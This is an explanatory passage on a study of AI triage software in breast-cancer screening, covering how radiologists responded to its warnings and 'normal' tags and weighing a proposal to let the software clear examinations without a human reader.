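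The warnings changed some decisions. Radiologists saw them on 2,233 examinations and accepted them on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other reader might have found some of these cancers anyway. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning. The tag may have made radiologists read faster, but the tagged examinations were probably also easier.

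Among the examinations tagged "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with the software and 25 in 107,164 without it, or 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate with the software could mean that the tag made radiologists less careful, but the counts are small, and the recall rate on these examinations was slightly higher with the software (1.2% against 1.1%). The comparison was also not randomised. Some radiologists looked at the tag first, read the "normal" examinations with the software and switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for this, but not these raw counts.

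The same uncertainty affects a proposal to let the software clear these examinations without a human reading them. In the group with the software, this would have avoided 1,885 false alarms and missed the 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. If the tag had already led radiologists to overlook cancers, the true number missed would be higher. To measure that effect, readers would have to judge the same examinations with and without the tag, and researchers would have to follow up the women the readers did not recall.
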